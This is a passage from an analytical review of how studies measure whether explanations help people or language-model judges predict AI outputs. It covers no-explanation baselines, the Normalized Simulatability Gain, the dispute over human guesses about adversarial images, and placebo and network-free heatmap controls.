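Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on the income data (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1 points) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (1.0 to 18.1). With 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold, one result on average would be significant even if no explanation helped. But most intervals reach about 10 points in each direction, so the study can't rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

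One failure shows how a reasonable-looking explanation can be useless for predicting the next output. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed. LIME gave five words with tiny weights, none of which suggested that the output would change. With explanations, 7 of 13 responses were correct.

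### Why the students beat 50% without explanations

Despite the balancing, participants scored 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes before they saw any explanation. They may have made some of the same mistakes as the networks, but they had also seen some of the networks' outputs. In the forward test, they could compare 16 outputs with the correct labels and notice, for instance, that the network tended to underestimate the income of people without a degree. In the counterfactual test, they knew how the network had classified an almost identical input.

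These baselines therefore reflect what participants learned about the model as well as their prior assumptions. In the occlusion experiment, by contrast, people without reference images were given only the photograph. Hase and Bansal included the examples to test what an explanation adds to examples of the model's behaviour, which anyone who can run the model can collect. This is a demanding test. To measure how much participants knew beforehand, the researchers would have needed another round of predictions before the first examples.

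The same people predicted the same inputs before and after seeing explanations, and in the forward test they also reread the examples in between. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group repeated the test without seeing explanations, so practice could account for part of the gains.

### Predicting a language model's yes or no

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and researchers have tested these self-explanations with similar before-and-after designs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 participants saw a question, the answer a "robot" (OpenAI's GPT-4) gave and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also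 saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Hong and Roth stressed in the instructions that participants should guess the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion.

Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. With a few hundred answers in each phase, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The explanations raised participants' confidence much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in an explanation.

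Telling people to predict the robot's answer can't help them if they don't know how the robot differs from them. They can still predict that it will give the answer they would give to the follow-up question, or that it will repeat its first answer. How well either strategy works depends on the follow-up questions, which Hong and Roth produced in seven ways.

Three of these methods usually changed the question only slightly, by adding a supporting fact, replacing a word with a related one, or changing a word such as "all" to "some". Participants without explanations were right on 76% to 82% of these follow-ups. In the full set of questions, the models' answers stayed the same on 60% to 65% of such follow-ups, so predicting the same answer again was a fairly good strategy. When language models wrote the follow-ups freely, answers stayed the same only about half of the time, and participants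 scored between 46% and 58%.

They did worst, at 36%, on follow-ups that changed a premise to reverse the correct answer. For example, the robot had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Most people would probably say yes, and anyone who expects the same answer from the robot will be wrong whenever it still answers no. The overall baseline of 61% averages results from these very different kinds of question, so it depends on the mix.

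### When the judge may decline to answer

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, called judges in this kind of study. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. People gained only 2 points, but the scoring was different. People had to choose an answer on every trial, while the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error.

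The results for GPT-4.1 with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, show how much this matters:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answered | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Correct among all questions | 48.8% | 69.3% |

About 17 of the 20.5 points gained came from answering more questions and 3 from answering more accurately. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its scores would have been about 69% and 79%, which would halve the gain to 10 points. The gain could be smaller still if the judge would have guessed better than chance on those questions.

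The explanations helped this judge answer many more questions with no loss of accuracy, but its 48.8% is not comparable with a forced-choice baseline. The judges were also poor substitutes for the participants. On questions that people had also answered, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched a person's prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

### Judges that classify the text themselves

Researchers use language models as judges because experiments with people are slow and expensive. But a capable judge can solve the task without help, so it may not need an explanation. Poché and colleagues' judges often scored above 50% on balanced sets of texts even without explanations. The researchers also tested whether adding explanations changed the judges' predictions.

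The study tested three kinds of explanation for the outputs of text classifiers: lists of concepts that a classifier associates with each class, weights for individual words, and written reasons. The four judges were fairly small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. For three of them, concepts improved predictions by only about 1 to 3 percentage points, and word weights and written reasons mostly made no detectable difference. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation than with none. On average, a judge's predictions under two different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when only one of the prompts contained explanations.

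The results on IMDB film reviews are the clearest evidence that judges gave their own answers instead of predicting the classifier's. With the task description, alone or with a list of concepts, every judge labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. But their answers matched the classifier's on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, which is no better than chance and is what the agreement formula predicts for a balanced test with independent errors.

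The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For a classifier that sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another listed only words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", as evidence against the class. The judge scored 71.2% with either method, presumably because it had already learned what dentists do.

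Telling a judge to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score. Another remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the judge must work out which class is which before answering. Explanations then helped much more, but Poché and colleagues showed that this could be misleading too. They wrote a deliberately empty explanation that named the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It scored 2.2 points more than the best real method and 13.8 points more than no explanation. When the judge could see the class names, the same explanation changed the score by only 0.2 points. Apparently the judge used it to decode the labels and then classified the texts itself.

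Real explanations helped most on a set of short texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges' own answers were less useful. This fits the idea that judges don't use explanations when they can solve the task themselves, but does not prove it. The explanations may also have contained little information about the classifiers.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

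Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about self-explanations. They tested 18 language models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most questions asked for a judgement about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave the company. Each of these pairs described two records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. One set of questions consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

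Five other runs of language models served as predictors. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer to it, and the second question, and predicted the answer to the second question both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. (Some predictors, such as GPT-5 mini, were also among the tested models.) The researchers then calculated the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

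NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The denominator is the largest possible gain over the baseline. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference on average, and a negative value means that they made predictions less accurate. With Gemma 3 4B's explanations, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, which gives an NSG of 36.5%.

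Dividing the gain by the available room for improvement can change how models rank, so the choice of scale needs care. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations added 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's added 7.8. But predictors had a higher baseline for Flash (74.6% against 71.6%), which left less room for improvement, so Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%).

Explanations improved predictions on average for all 18 models. Baselines ranged from 64% to 75%, gains from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG also varied widely by topic, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

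### Sharing a model's answers without being right

On questions that had a correct answer, the tested models gave it only about 58% of the time, so a predictor that always answered correctly would have matched them only that often. Knowing the correct answers therefore can't explain the baselines in this study. The predictors must have relied on something else, such as the model's first answer or a tendency to misjudge the same cases as the model. A person's or a model's own answer can be wrong and still be a good prediction if the tested model is wrong in the same way.

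Mayne and colleagues found further support for this when they measured the baseline again for the Qwen 3 models, this time showing three predictors only the second question, so that they had no information about the tested model. The smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, nearly always gave the same answer within a dataset. The predictors judged the cases differently and predicted its answers poorly. Compared with this lower baseline, seeing the model's first answer and explanation together improved predictions more than for any other model in the family, although its explanations had the lowest NSG in the main test. The gain was large because the model behaved unusually, and seeing one of its answers revealed much of that behaviour.

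The gain also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalizing narrows this difference but does not remove it, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4.1 likewise gained less than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Hong and Roth's study. A result from one predictor is therefore weak evidence of how much the same explanations would help another, let alone a person.

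### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can improve predictions by revealing how this particular model decides, or by helping the predictor think about the task, as a hint from anyone else would. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

The borrowed explanations worked almost as well as a model's own. Average NSG in the five model families ranged from 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and from 28% to 33% with borrowed ones, so borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The difference was statistically significant in every family, but it was only 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, or roughly one percentage point of accuracy.

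Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent across model families, but most of the improvement in prediction does not depend on such knowledge. Models with similar training may give similar weight to a patient's age or cholesterol, so one model's explanation can also fairly describe another's reasons. The small advantage therefore probably understates how much the explanations reveal about the models' behaviour.

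Explanations may help partly by correcting a general assumption that the model's answer will change when the question does. When a tested model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation that mentions several reasons for an answer may lead predictors to expect that changing one detail will not reverse the answer, whichever model wrote the explanation. Telling predictors that they expected too many changes might have had some of the same effect.

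*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge predicted the tested model's exact answer to the second question, which could be a name, a date or a statement that the passage contained no answer. Explanations written after the first answer raised the share of exact matches by only about 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. But Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of other models, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question asked when that office was founded. This fact helps to predict the answer of any model that reads the passage carefully, because it shows that the question has no answer.

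Someone who only wants to predict a model's next answer can use a good hint from any source, but a general hint is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the model follows the reasons it gives. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle it cited was sensible, and another model might equally have given it, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

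## The dispute over above-chance guesses about adversarial images

When a network is usually right, people can predict many of its answers by giving their own. That should not work for adversarial images, which are designed to make a network give an answer that looks absurd to people. Some, called fooling images, are apparently meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. Others, called perturbed images, are ordinary pictures with small changes that make a network mistake them for something else.

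In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could guess the network's answers at above-chance rates. Participants received no explanation of the network, so all of their scores are no-explanation baselines. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments and concluded that the agreement between people and the network was weak and depended on the images and labels. The two groups mostly agree about the numbers but interpret them differently.

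### Guessing what a machine called an image

Zhou and Firestone responded to an earlier claim that networks confidently classify some images that are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. In the first experiment, 200 people took part online, and 185 remained after exclusions. Participants saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels. One was the label the CNN AlexNet had given the image, and the other was picked at random from the labels of the other 47 images.

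Participants chose the network's label on 74% of trials. Ninety-eight percent of participants chose it more often than expected by chance, and on 45 of the 48 images, most people preferred it to the random label.

Zhou and Firestone recognised that people might succeed for a shallow reason, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are golden. In the second experiment they therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Next they showed all 48 labels at once. Other experiments used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated 3D objects with misleading textures.

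Zhou and Firestone reported the average agreement only for the first experiment. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the rest:

| Images and options | Average agreement | Expected from guessing | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
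| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% | 79% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% | 81% |
| Static, one label and eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits, nine possible misreadings | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to a network's mistakes than people had assumed, and that humans and networks use some of the same image features. They did not think participants had truly recognised most of the images, and they doubted that people could decipher images with only tiny changes to each pixel.

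With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the network's answer equally often whether they were asked to guess that answer or to say what the image was. So there is no sign that they knew anything about the network beyond what they themselves saw in the image.

### Most people above chance

The 98% in the first experiment is the share of participants who beat chance by any margin, not the share of answers that matched the network's.

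The difference is largest with 48 labels. Guessing then gives an average of one match in 48 trials, so a participant with two matches is above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as above chance. The actual figures in these two experiments were 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images.

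The share of people who score above chance also depends on the length of the test. Someone with a true accuracy of 55% will get more than half the answers right about three times in four on a test of 48 two-choice trials, and about 99 times in 100 on a test of 480. A high share can therefore show that an effect is unlikely to be due to luck, even if the effect is small.

The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counted only people whose own score was significantly above chance, which reduced the share in the second experiment from 91% to 31%. Both figures are about what one would expect from an average agreement of 61.6%. A person needs 32 correct answers out of 48 to be significantly above chance. If everyone had a true accuracy of 61.6%, about 95% of people would get more than half of the answers right and about 28% would get at least 32 right.

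The two counts also have different chance levels. If everyone guessed, about half would pass the first test but only 1 or 2% would pass the second, so the 31% does not correct the 91%. Firestone seems to have made the same objection to an early draft by Dujmović and colleagues. He was one of the paper's reviewers, and *eLife* published the reviews and responses with it. One reviewer writes as a co-author of the 2019 study, so is presumably Firestone. This reviewer pointed out that the draft compared a count with a chance level of 45% to one with a chance level of 5%, and Dujmović and colleagues removed the comparison.

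On a short test, the stricter count can make a clear effect look negligible. It included only 8.4% of participants in the static experiment, although people as a group did better than chance on all eight images. Each person had only eight trials, and the blog's code used a 99% interval here instead of the usual 95%. A participant therefore needed five matches to be counted, while guessing would give one on average.

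The reviewer defended the original count with an analogy to dieting. Showing that 95% of dieters lost some weight would refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, even if none of them lost much. In the final paper, Dujmović and colleagues accepted that such a count can show whether agreement is above chance, but argued that the average better measures how much agreement there is. The average is more useful for measuring what an explanation adds, because that gain is a difference between two averages.

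### Most images above chance

Counting images instead of people shows whether the effect extends across the test material. Two invented examples with an average of about 60% show how far the two counts can diverge:

- If ten of 48 images are obvious to everyone and people guess on the other 38, about 95% of people will score above 50%. Only ten images contribute to the effect, although about half of the others will also end up slightly above 50% by luck.
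- If one person in five knows every answer and the rest guess, nearly every image will be above 50%. But only about 60% of people will be, and most of those will have been lucky.

The real data were somewhat like the first example. When people answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, agreement was above chance for 39 images, but significantly so for only 27. Dujmović and colleagues describe the other 21 as at or below chance, although 12 of them were slightly above it. They argue that a subset of the images produced most of the agreement. The reviewer objected that this subset was a majority, and that in the easier first experiment agreement was significantly above chance for about 85% of the images.

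Some of the images that people matched easily were hardly adversarial, such as one that the network labeled a chain-link fence and that does look like one. Others only shared a feature with the labeled object, such as the repeated rectangles in an image labeled a computer keyboard. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular choice among the 48, and a different label was the most popular for more than three-quarters of the images.

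In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, an earlier conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), people chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. For one kind of fooling image, agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across images. An average over such different images is a poor guide to how well people would do on another set.

### Ruling out a poor alternative

People may have done well by elimination, as in tests of single units. A person who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob may see something like a bagel in it, or may only see that it looks nothing like a pinwheel. Ruling out the random label on 48% of trials and guessing on the rest would give the 74% found in the first experiment.

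To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 images and gave each one four labels. For one group of 100 people, the three wrong labels came at random from the original set. For another 100, they chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the network classified an image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a bright orange curve too.

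People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competitive, where guessing would give 25%. Both groups saw the same images with the same network answers, so the difference of 21 percentage points came from the wrong labels alone. People would score about 49.8% if they could rule out two of the three wrong labels and then guessed between the remaining two options.

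If researchers used these images to test an explanation method, the baseline would depend largely on their choice of labels. An explanation that raised accuracy to 60% would seem to add 10 points with random labels and more than 30 with competitive ones. Both baselines would be valid, but they would measure different abilities. With random labels, people only have to tell a volcano from unrelated objects, while with competitive labels they have to tell it from other things with an orange curve.

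Zhou and Firestone had already found that people's agreement with the network fell from 74% to 62% when the alternative was the network's second choice. They took the remaining agreement as evidence that people can appreciate deeper features of the images. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the network was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice need not be the label that people find most tempting.

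Their own labels had the opposite problem. The reviewer called the method almost "double-dipping", because the researchers picked labels that looked right to them and then found that other people liked those labels too. They acknowledged this risk, and in a later experiment they based the competitive labels on suggestions from 20 other people. The choice then relied less on the researchers' own judgment, but labels were still selected because people found them plausible. Using such labels tests whether people prefer the network's answer to the best human alternatives, which is a much harder test than whether they see any connection between the image and the network's label.

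Agreement depends on the number of labels as well as their quality, so the same ability can produce both 74% agreement with two labels and 10% with 48. In a standard psychophysics model, each label gives people a noisy impression of how well it fits, the right label fits somewhat better on average, and people choose the label with the strongest impression. If the right label's advantage is large enough to produce 74% with two labels, the model predicts about 53% with four random labels and 12% with 48. The observed scores were 50% and 10%. The match is only approximate because the model treats all images as equally difficult, which they were not. But it shows that the low score with 48 labels is no reason to think people knew less than the first experiment suggested.

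People can also rule out options by remembering their earlier choices. In the static experiment, the same eight images stayed on the screen while the label changed, and accuracy rose from about 25% on the first trial to about 36% on the last. Zhou and Firestone attributed the rise to practice. The blog post suggests that people learned to tell the images apart and avoided the ones they had already chosen. This strategy only helps people who already have some idea of which image goes with which label. Someone who assigns the eight images to the eight labels at random, using each once, still gets one right on average, the same as guessing.

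### Images with little or no agreement

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people and networks represent certain categories, such as penguins or tile roofs, in similar ways. If they do, people should find one fooling image from such a category about as easy to label as another. The researchers asked 100 people which of five images looked most and least like their category, for each of ten categories. Other participants then labelled either the best or the worst images, choosing between the network's label and three random others. Agreement with the network was well above the 25% chance level for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", agreement fell from 75% with the original image to about 17% with a different one.

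The reviewer thought this was unsurprising, since people had picked the worst images because they didn't resemble their labels. He argued that the important question is what the algorithm tends to produce, and that the 2019 study was fairer because it used the images from the paper by the algorithm's creators. However, researchers may publish their most striking examples, so a random sample of the algorithm's output would be a better test.

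In another experiment, people chose from ten labels, so random guessing would score 10%. They scored 26% on images that had fooled networks trained on photographs. On images that had fooled a network trained on handwritten digits, they scored 13.5% when the images had regular patterns, which was significantly above chance, and 10.4% when the images were noisy, which was not.

Dujmović and colleagues attributed the 13.5% agreement partly to a preference for answering 0 or 1. They reported that agreement fell to 10.2% on 16 of the 20 digit images after they accounted for this, apparently by leaving out images the network had labelled 0 or 1. But the network assigned each digit equally often, so a fixed preference for any digit gives an average of exactly 10%. Leaving out only the images on which the preference helps makes the score unfairly low. To do better than 10% overall, people must choose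 0 or 1 more often when the image gives them some reason to, even if only a round shape.

The clearest case of no agreement between people and networks came from static-like images. The researchers repeatedly adjusted random pixels until a network classified them as a particular object with more than 99% confidence. On each trial, 200 participants saw three such images and five photographs of the object, and had to pick the matching image. They scored at chance for both networks tested, and no individual image was matched significantly more often than chance. The reviewer considered this the most interesting result in the paper. He suggested that limits of human eyesight might explain it, in which case it would be little evidence about how people recognise objects.

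Some adversarial images fool only the network they were made for, so the last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. People scored above chance with random labels but below chance with competitive ones. They agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they shared ideas about what the images looked like, but these ideas led them to different answers from the networks'.

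### What the scores say about human and machine vision

By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that people make educated guesses from what they see. The reviewer said this had always been the original authors' view. Dujmović and colleagues disagreed, citing the 2019 paper's claims about deeper features and "surprisingly universal agreement".

The modest version of the 2019 conclusion is sound. The scores of 74%, and of 10% with 48 labels, show that the images contained something people could connect with the labels. But they do not show that people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. People may be able to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" by colour alone, while the network may rely on something else.

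The critics' conclusion, that humans and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways, also goes beyond the choice data. These networks have to pick one of their labels even if none fits. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. People know the cloud only looks like a dog, but a network with no label for "cloud" cannot make that distinction. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues more generally that people and machines may behave differently because they work under different constraints, including a limited choice of answers, even if their underlying abilities are similar.

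Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the image and not the labels. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to push networks towards one of two wrong labels, then showed people each picture briefly and had them choose between the two. People chose the label that the alteration favoured significantly more than half of the time. This indicates that the alteration itself affected their choice, though the effects were small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify small photographs altered to fool networks. This is weaker evidence that people and networks are similar, because both can be wrong and still give different answers.

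*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used closely matched alternatives in a study of sound. The sounds were distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition system can decode but that people reportedly hear as noise. On each trial, participants heard the same clip forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained English. Both versions had the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so participants could not use those features to choose between them. They could still tell which was speech, even though listeners in an earlier study had been unable to write down the words. In further experiments, people completed familiar phrases and solved simple sums that they heard in this distorted form, which required understanding some of the words.

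## What different control conditions remove

When researchers test an explanation, the result depends on what the control group sees, just as results in the dispute over adversarial images depended heavily on the labels people could choose from. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments with heatmaps and found that the heatmaps' apparent benefit varied greatly with the comparison condition.

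Anything that helps both groups equally cancels out when an experimenter subtracts one group's score from the other's. If only one group sees examples of the model's outputs, the difference in scores includes the effect of whatever people learned from those examples. Choosing a control therefore means deciding which influences both groups should share.

### Five kinds of control

| What the control group sees | What cancels out | What can still affect the difference |
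|---|---|---|
| Only the test question | Prior assumptions and cues in the answer options | Examples that come with the explanation; extra effort because there is more to study |
| Examples of the model's outputs | Prior assumptions and what people learn by watching the model | Extra effort because there is more to study |
| Examples with an uninformative explanation | Also the effect of having something to study that looks like an explanation | Boredom or distraction caused by the empty explanation |
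| Examples with an explanation of something else | Also the explanation's format and level of detail | Misleading or accidentally useful content in the substitute |
| Examples with a simpler explanation | Also whatever the simpler explanation teaches | Differences in how easy the two explanations are to use |

The occlusion experiment used the control in the first row, and Hase and Bansal's tests of two classifiers used the one in the second.

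A placebo explanation tells people nothing they didn't already know. Another kind of control gives them a specific explanation, but of a different input or process. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) showed some participants heatmaps of the most conspicuous object in a photograph, with the same instructions as for real classifier heatmaps. The middle-ranking photographs in the 2026 test of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 had a similar purpose.

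A substitute heatmap shown to a control group can be useful by accident. If a classifier recognises a dog by its head, a map of conspicuous objects may well mark the head too. People who see that map learn something true about the classifier, so subtracting their score from that of people who saw the real heatmap understates how much the real heatmap helps.

Using a simpler explanation as the control can show whether a complicated method is worth the trouble, but not whether either explanation is better than none.

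### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used two controls in one experiment. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** The network had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
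- **Leaves:** The network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** The network was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused the two species.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. The five examples remained available during the test. One group saw only the examples. Six groups also saw heatmaps of the examples, each made with a different explanation method. The eighth group saw heatmaps computed without the network, which marked whatever stood out visually. Nobody saw heatmaps for the test photographs, so participants could not read the answer directly from a heatmap.

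The researchers included the network-free heatmaps in case seeing any heatmap, whatever it showed, made people more engaged. They called these heatmaps non-informative, but the heatmaps do show what is visually conspicuous, so they are better described as explanations of something other than the network.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for both control groups and for the method with the highest average in each task:

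| Task | Heatmaps | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| | Network-free | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| | Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| Leaves | None | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 75.2 |
| | Network-free | 72.0 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| | SmoothGrad | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| Kit fox or red fox | None | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
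| | Network-free | 60.7 | 59.2 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| | Saliency | 61.7 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 60.0 |

In the wolf task, participants shown Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad heatmaps did significantly better than those shown no heatmaps. In the leaf task, the same was true of Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method gave a significant improvement in the fox task, where participants using the best method did about as well as those without heatmaps. Grad-CAM was clearly the best method in the wolf task, but in the fox task participants who used it averaged about 6 percentage points lower than those without heatmaps.

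Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's work well when a network relies on a large area like the background, and finer ones when it relies on the veins or edges of a leaf. They think heatmaps failed in the fox task because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if both foxes have similar ears.

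The leaf task shows how much the examples alone can teach. The participants were not botanists, yet those without heatmaps were right 70% of the time after five examples and 79% after fifteen. Compared with theoretical chance, SmoothGrad would seem to add 35 points. Compared with people who saw the same examples, it added 10. (Colin and colleagues express such gains as a ratio to the baseline.)

In the other two tasks, the researchers balanced the network's correct and incorrect outputs, as Hase and Bansal had done, but people without heatmaps still averaged about 60%.

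### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

The network-free heatmaps lowered average accuracy in two of the three tasks, by 3.0 points for wolves and 3.8 for foxes, but accuracy in the leaf task was 1.6 points higher with them. Colin and colleagues nevertheless wrote that these heatmaps reduced people's ability to predict the network, "suggesting that giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". They reported which methods were significantly better than the baseline, but not whether the network-free heatmaps were significantly worse.

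Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a later version of the wolf task, individual scores in the two control groups had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With 30 people per group, that gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 5 points. A gap of 3 points is therefore compatible with no harm or with harm of more than 10 points.

The largest of the nine gaps (three sessions in each of three tasks) was 10.3 points, in the last session of the fox task. Each group gave about 210 answers in that session, so the gap is slightly more than two standard errors even if every answer is independent. With nine gaps, luck alone would produce at least one that large in roughly a quarter of such experiments.

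Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the design in *VisionLogic* with 465 people and different explanation methods. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with photographs of otters and beavers. People with control heatmaps again did slightly worse on average than people with none, by 5.2 points for wolves, 0.2 for otters and beavers, and 6.0 for foxes. None of these differences was statistically significant.

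The fox result came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.138 after correction for ten comparisons between groups. The uncorrected value, about 0.014, would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had planned only that comparison, but they had not. The overall test for any difference between the five groups in that task was also not significant.

It is also unclear whether these control heatmaps were made without using the network. Geng and colleagues call them "bottom-up saliency maps" but cite the paper that introduced Saliency, a method that uses the network.

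Accuracy was lower with the control heatmaps than with no heatmaps in five of the six comparisons across the two studies, so the control heatmaps plausibly reduce accuracy slightly, though this is not established. If they do, their content may be the reason. In the wolf task, a map of conspicuous things probably often marks the animal, while the network relied on the background, so someone who trusted the map would look in the wrong place. Comparing a method with such a misleading control would exaggerate the method's benefit. Grad-CAM's advantage in the wolf task is 21 points over no heatmaps and 24 over the network-free ones.

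### Placebo explanations

Placebos avoid this problem because they make no specific claim that could mislead. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested them with chess puzzles. During practice, a computer recommended a better move after each mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. The placebo group also read a comment such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew, since the computer always recommended the best move. A third group got a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help, with more points for using fewer moves and less time.

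On the test, people who had read useful reasons averaged 0.129, compared with 0.110 for those who had read no comments and 0.102 for the placebo group, who had read empty comments. Only the difference between the useful-reasons and placebo groups was significant. During practice, however, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group with no comments, so a researcher who measured only practice performance might have concluded that the empty comments taught people something.

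The participants' ratings did not reflect the test scores. The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the computer's explanations had helped. Only about 30 people in each group gave ratings, so this does not prove that the groups were equally satisfied.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a larger study by the same researchers, had 189 people and a more careful analysis. Participants had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, and an online calculator supplied the correct answer. A placebo explanation might be that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. A useful explanation would add that the person was expected to live long, so waiting for higher monthly payments was worthwhile.

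| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test |
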